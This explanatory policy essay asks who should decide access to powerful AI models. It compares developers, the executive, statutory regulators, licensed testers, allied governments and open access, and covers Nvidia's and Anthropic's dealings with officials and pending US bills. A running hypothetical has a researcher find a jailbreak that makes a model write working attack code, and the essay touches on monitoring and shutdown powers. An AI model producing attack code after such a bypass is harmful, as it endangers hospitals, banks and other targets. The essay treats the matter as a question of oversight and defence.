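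On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Its statement also praised the first Trump administration. Nvidia risked little by angering officials who were about to leave, and it could hope to persuade their successors.

Three months later, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing, with an expected charge of up to $5.5 billion. It published no comparable attack, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American chip controls a "failure" in May. Huang met Trump in July, and within days the company said the government had promised to grant licences. Firms may speak more carefully to officials they will need again. Nvidia's two responses are better evidence of this than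 a comparison of Apple with Anthropic, because they come from the same company and concern similar products.

### Why the cases cannot settle the cause

Anthropic softened its tone as the government was lifting the restrictions, and by 30 June it had most of what it wanted. It would have written much the same post whether it feared another order, was concerned about the share sale or was truly satisfied with the talks. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI does not help to separate these explanations, because OpenAI faced neither a legal order nor an accusation.

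The successful listing also proves little, because investors may have liked Anthropic's restraint or may simply have looked at its revenue. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports an offer price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened 34% higher, which is consistent with other reports of a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

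The known examples are also unusually public. Is-informed letters are private, and a company that complies with one without announcing it never becomes a case study, so silence may be the normal response.

Internal records would be better evidence, but they seldom become public. The Pentagon lawsuit produced some, including polite emails between Amodei and Under Secretary Michael, which show that public tone can be misleading.

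## Who should decide who gets access

Suppose an American company releases a hosted model with strong hacking skills. Three days later, an outside researcher reports a serious bypass, a prompt that makes the model write working attack code no other public model would produce. Nobody knows how many attackers have the technique, and hospitals, banks and software teams are already using the model to find flaws in their own systems. Someone has to decide whether to leave the model on, tighten its filters, limit it to vetted users or withdraw it.

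Six answers to who should make that choice came up in 2026, though few people hold any of them in a pure form. Five tests help to compare them:

- **Expertise:** does the decision-maker understand the model and the threat?
- **Speed:** can it act within hours or days?
- **Accountability:** does it have to explain its decisions and answer for mistakes?
- **Resistance to abuse:** can it withstand political or commercial pressure?
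- **Defence:** can people who need the model to protect their systems keep using it?

### The developer decides

Some people think the developer should decide who gets access. The developer built the model, sees how people use it and can change a filter the same day. People harmed by a bad decision can sue the developer. They conclude that the law should require developers to disclose how they manage risk and should deal with harm after it happens, rather than have officials approve models first.

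Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, made a similar proposal in *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional in October 2025. He would require large developers to publish their approach to safety testing and would otherwise rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case. He also asked Congress to bar states from passing several kinds of AI law, but only for three years. Ball was writing six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

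The main objection to letting developers decide who gets access is that they earn money while a model stays on sale, but other people suffer most of the damage from an attack. A hospital may never learn which model its attackers used, so it may have nobody to sue. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls liability vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own. He also quotes Dario Amodei as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

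Defenders of this answer can point to costly decisions companies have made without a government order. Anthropic has postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. But both companies want standards that would bind their competitors, which suggests they don't expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

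In the hypothetical case, the developer would probably tighten the filter on Thursday night and keep selling the model, which could well be the best response. But if the new filter failed, nobody outside the company could make the developer do more.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want developers to agree on common standards. In the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), they propose two principles. The first is an adjustable limit on how much smarter than people AI systems may become. The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

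They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the correct next word at the *i*-th of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5.

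Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also not help with Thursday's bypass, because it describes the model and not the safeguards around it. The essay is mainly about how capable a model developers should build, and barely covers who may use it.

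In their essay, Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they name no regulator, inspector or penalty. Their plan would therefore depend on competitors keeping an agreement that nobody enforces. OpenAI has elsewhere called for mandatory testing, so the essay is only part of its position.

### The executive decides case by case

The Trump administration denies that it approves companies' releases, and it has not set out a general defence of deciding case by case. Its actions and public statements still amount to an argument:

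1. Only a few models are dangerous enough to concern the government.
2. Officials know things about foreign attackers that companies don't.
3. Binding rules for the whole industry would slow American developers and help China catch up.
4. The government should therefore leave most models alone and use its existing powers when one of them worries it.

The third premise explains much of the administration's resistance to legislation. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). After Amodei and other executives called for slower development in September, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as WLRN's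 *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was less dismissive but said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

The worry about China is reasonable. Amodei himself says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wants a waiting period of up to 90 days before developers can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If China did not slow down, a full 90-day delay in American progress would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because other research could continue during the wait. Amodei also wants to slow China by blocking its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. But the worry about China applies to any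 rule that slows American developers, and it does not justify letting officials intervene without published criteria.

Discretion also lets officials punish a company they dislike, as a federal judge found they did to Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. The president answers to voters, and companies can go to court, but voters can hardly judge decisions whose reasons are secret, and Legion's lawsuit over the June order ended without a ruling.

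In the hypothetical case, the Commerce Department could send a letter by Thursday evening. If the bypass is serious, that speed is valuable. But unless the developer could tell foreign users from Americans, hospitals and banks would lose access to the model along with the attackers, as customers did in June.

### A regulator decides under a statute

Amodei wants Congress to create the power that the administration has been improvising. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares advanced models to aircraft, which can bring great benefits but also kill many people if built badly. He concludes that models should be tested and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that threatens public safety. He welcomed the executive order of 2 June as a step in this direction.

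Amodei would let officials use this power only against unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Officials would have to consider an outside assessment, and the law would have to protect against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He did not say how the law should do this, although much of the disagreement over the June order was about that question.

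*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published in The Decoder, describes the framework that Anthropic released with the essay. The framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Amodei published five principles for legislation on 30 November, a few hours before OpenAI's essay appeared. This table is based on the list in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

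| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training, internal use and release, with public reports of serious incidents |
| Testing and audit | Mandatory tests by an agency or licensed outsiders; officials could block release, training or internal use under a defined procedure |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts inside the company, with access similar to an employee's |
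| Waiting period | About 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one; an agency could extend this |
| Standards that rise with capability | Power to block training or use if a model passes a set level without matching safeguards |

The second and fifth principles matter most for customers, because they would let officials keep a model off the market. Amodei's June proposal dealt with deployment, but these principles in the November plan would also let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, Amodei praises voluntary agreements such as the White House accord but warns that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

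Critics attack the plan from opposite sides. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI behave well, but not how to make the officials who can shut it down behave well. Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan is too weak and wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Zvi supports much of the plan but doubts that the reports and tests would have "teeth", since a company could comply with the wording of the law while ignoring its purpose.

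Le Pogam's objection is the most relevant to access, because a statute does not remove politics from the agency that applies it. A statute can still make abuse harder to hide. An official who must make a specific finding, give reasons and defend them in court has less freedom than one who can send a private letter. The difference would depend on the statute's wording and on whether judges were willing to question national security claims.

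The comparison with aviation only partly supports Amodei. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the plane's second fatal crash, which shows that a regulator with emergency powers can act quickly. But China and the EU had grounded the plane sooner, and the US regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying it.

The statute would need a similar emergency power and a short reporting deadline to deal with the bypass found on Thursday. Anthropic's June framework gave developers 15 days to report serious incidents to the agency, so a company could comply and still leave officials uninformed for two weeks after the discovery.

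### Bills before Congress

By early December Congress had passed none of the main proposals for blocking a model. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

| Proposal | Power it would create | Status |
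|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In House committees since July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge it in federal court | Still under negotiation in September, with no published text |
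| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in July; Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in September |
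| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | A ban on models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place | Planned |

Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 members of the House. That makes safety legislation more likely, but President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and around 30 House Republicans.

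The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the commerce secretary, whose department issued the June order. The bill's text, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which would at least give a judge a standard to apply. In the hypothetical case, the secretary could argue that mass hacking was impending, while the developer could argue that a technique nobody had yet used did not meet the standard.

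These proposals mainly limit the states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Industry groups prefer a single national rulebook. The trade association CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

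None of these accounts mentions a clause that would end the Commerce Department's power to send is-informed letters. If Congress created a careful procedure but left the existing power in place, a secretary who could not meet the new standard might still send a letter. A law meant to end case-by-case control would have to specify which procedure applies to hosted models.

### Would the rules protect incumbents?

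Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks has accused Anthropic since 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Le Pogam similarly argues that companies with large legal teams would write rules nobody else could afford to follow. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators would come from a network of organisations tied to Anthropic by money, friendship and marriage.

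There is some evidence that Anthropic tries to shape the law in detail. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that it had been promoting in Congress, and one of its lobbyists publicly promised to revise the text, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. However, promoting a bill is ordinary lobbying and does not show that the bill would harm competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because capture usually develops slowly and out of sight, while the public is watching the AI debate and distrusts the industry.

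Trump and Sacks also disagree about the effects of regulation. Trump suggested that strong rules could bankrupt the companies asking for them, while Sacks thinks the rules would protect Anthropic. Both could be right about different rules, so the wording of the rules matters more than Anthropic's motives.

The thresholds in the proposals would exempt most start-ups. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model would fall well below Anthropic's proposed thresholds for revenue and research spending. A fast-growing rival would face the full burden of the rules as it approached the frontier, just when it began to threaten the leading companies, but also when its models began to pose the risks the rules are meant to address.

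Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. ChinaTalk estimates that training the largest Chinese open models took twice as much computing as the threshold in Anthropic's framework, but only a fifth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework could therefore cover open competitors that the House bill would not, if they also met the framework's financial test. Open-weight developers would find it even harder to comply with a duty to be able to shut a model down, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, because they cannot recall weights they have published.

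Such rules could have a real safety purpose and still benefit companies that sell hosted access. Congress could reduce that advantage by paying for tests of open models and publishing the reasons for its thresholds. It could also bar evaluators with financial ties to any developer, which would address part of Hot Air's complaint.

### Licensed testers decide

The government's own testing centre is small, so some people would rather rely on outside specialists. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports a system in which the government would license competing private testers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Testers could then improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change a law.

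Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to hire a licensed testing organisation to assess continually whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks. The testers could see unredacted records at any time. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. They could not block the model. Amodei's plan also leaves that decision to the government, so both proposals would let testers influence access but not decide it.

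The most serious problem is that a tester has a reason to be lenient with a developer that chooses and pays it. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive when they gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Fathom responds that a tester could lose its licence, and the bill would also forbid testers to misrepresent their findings, but these measures would penalise a tester only after a mistake. It would be safer for the government to assign testers to developers and pay the testers from a common fee.

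Testers also need enough access to do their work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Zvi says the companies have not fully delivered it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

In the hypothetical case, if the testers confirm the bypass on Friday and take the full 72 hours to refer it, the secretary would hear from them on Monday, a week after the release. That is too slow for a first response, but an independent finding within a week is more than the public received in June.

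### Governments agree on common rules

A hospital in Canada or a bank in France that depends on an American model has no say in any of the arrangements so far. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate safety standards, share chips and deny them to adversaries. Developers could meet compatible requirements in several countries, and allied governments would work together on cyber defence. Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition could not have overruled the June order. It could, however, have made an order against allied users harder to justify.

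In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. But they thought stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like "a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

Agreements between governments are slow, and a coalition of democracies would exclude China, whose developers publish the strongest open-weight models. Amodei hopes the benefits of joining would attract more countries over time and limits on chips would hold back those that stayed out. That could take years, and meanwhile a Chinese developer could publish a model with a similar capability.

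No group of governments could have negotiated a response to the bypass between Thursday and the weekend, but they could agree beforehand on whom to warn and which hospitals, utilities and emergency services should keep access during an investigation. Such an agreement would be modest, but it would directly address what went wrong for foreign users in June.

### No one may withhold a model

Some people think concentrated access is more dangerous than wide access. If only a few companies or agencies have the best models, they gain power over everyone else, and many defenders must work with weaker tools. Withholding a model also gains little time, since open-weight models have been matching earlier American ones within months. People who hold this view would rather spread the technology and strengthen the systems it might be used to attack.

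The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to this view in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, though they do not claim that a developer must publish everything it builds. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to prepare for catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. OpenAI has also endorsed some of this reasoning. Its *Introducing AI Futures* includes the principle that law should, where possible, empower individuals and small organisations "rather than centralizing power".

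Amodei shares the concern about concentration of power. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to companies or governments, but he concludes that both need checks on their power, not that everyone should have access to every model.

His best reason is that defence does not always catch up with attack. Software owners can repair a flaw once they know about it, but in biology, he argues, attackers may have a lasting advantage. A rule against withholding models would also have stopped Project Glasswing from giving defenders a head start. Supporters of open access can reply that those who withheld Mythos Preview also chose which defenders got it, and left out most. That is a good argument for giving more defenders access, but a weaker one for giving attackers the same model on the same day.

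Under this answer, nobody would withdraw the model on Thursday. The researcher could publish the technique, and defenders could use the same attack code to test their systems. Large companies might repair their software within days, but a small hospital without security staff might take months.

### The six answers compared

| Who decides | Expertise | Speed | Accountability | Resistance to abuse | Defence |
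|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High on the model, lower on foreign threats | Hours | Low, mostly through later lawsuits | Weak against commercial pressure | Good, but the company picks who qualifies |
| Executive | Good intelligence, limited testing staff | Hours | Low while reasons stay secret | Weak against political pressure | Poor in June |
| Regulator under a statute | Depends on its budget | Days, with an emergency power | High if it must give reasons and courts can review them | Better, though incumbents may shape the rules | Good if an order can exempt vetted users |
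| Licensed testers | High with full access | Days | Moderate, through their licences | Depends on who pays them | Little direct effect |
| Governments together | High if they share test results | Months, unless they plan ahead | Low, because voters have little influence | Fairly good, since one government cannot act alone | Best for allies |
| No one | None needed | Immediate | None | No gatekeeper to corrupt | Widest access, for attackers too |

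The ratings for the developer and the executive reflect what they did in 2026. The other ratings are based mostly on proposals, which look tidier than working institutions. A new regulator could be underfunded, slow or partisan, and the EU's powers are largely untested, so they don't show whether this would happen.

No single body does well on both speed and accountability, but a law could divide the work. For the bypass found on Thursday, it could require the developer to tighten its filters and tell the regulator within a day. The regulator could then suspend public access for a week, except for hospitals and other defenders it had vetted before the release. The suspension would end unless independent testers confirmed the danger and the regulator published its reasons, which the developer could challenge in court. A mistaken order would deprive the public of access for a week, but would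 not affect most of the vetted defenders.
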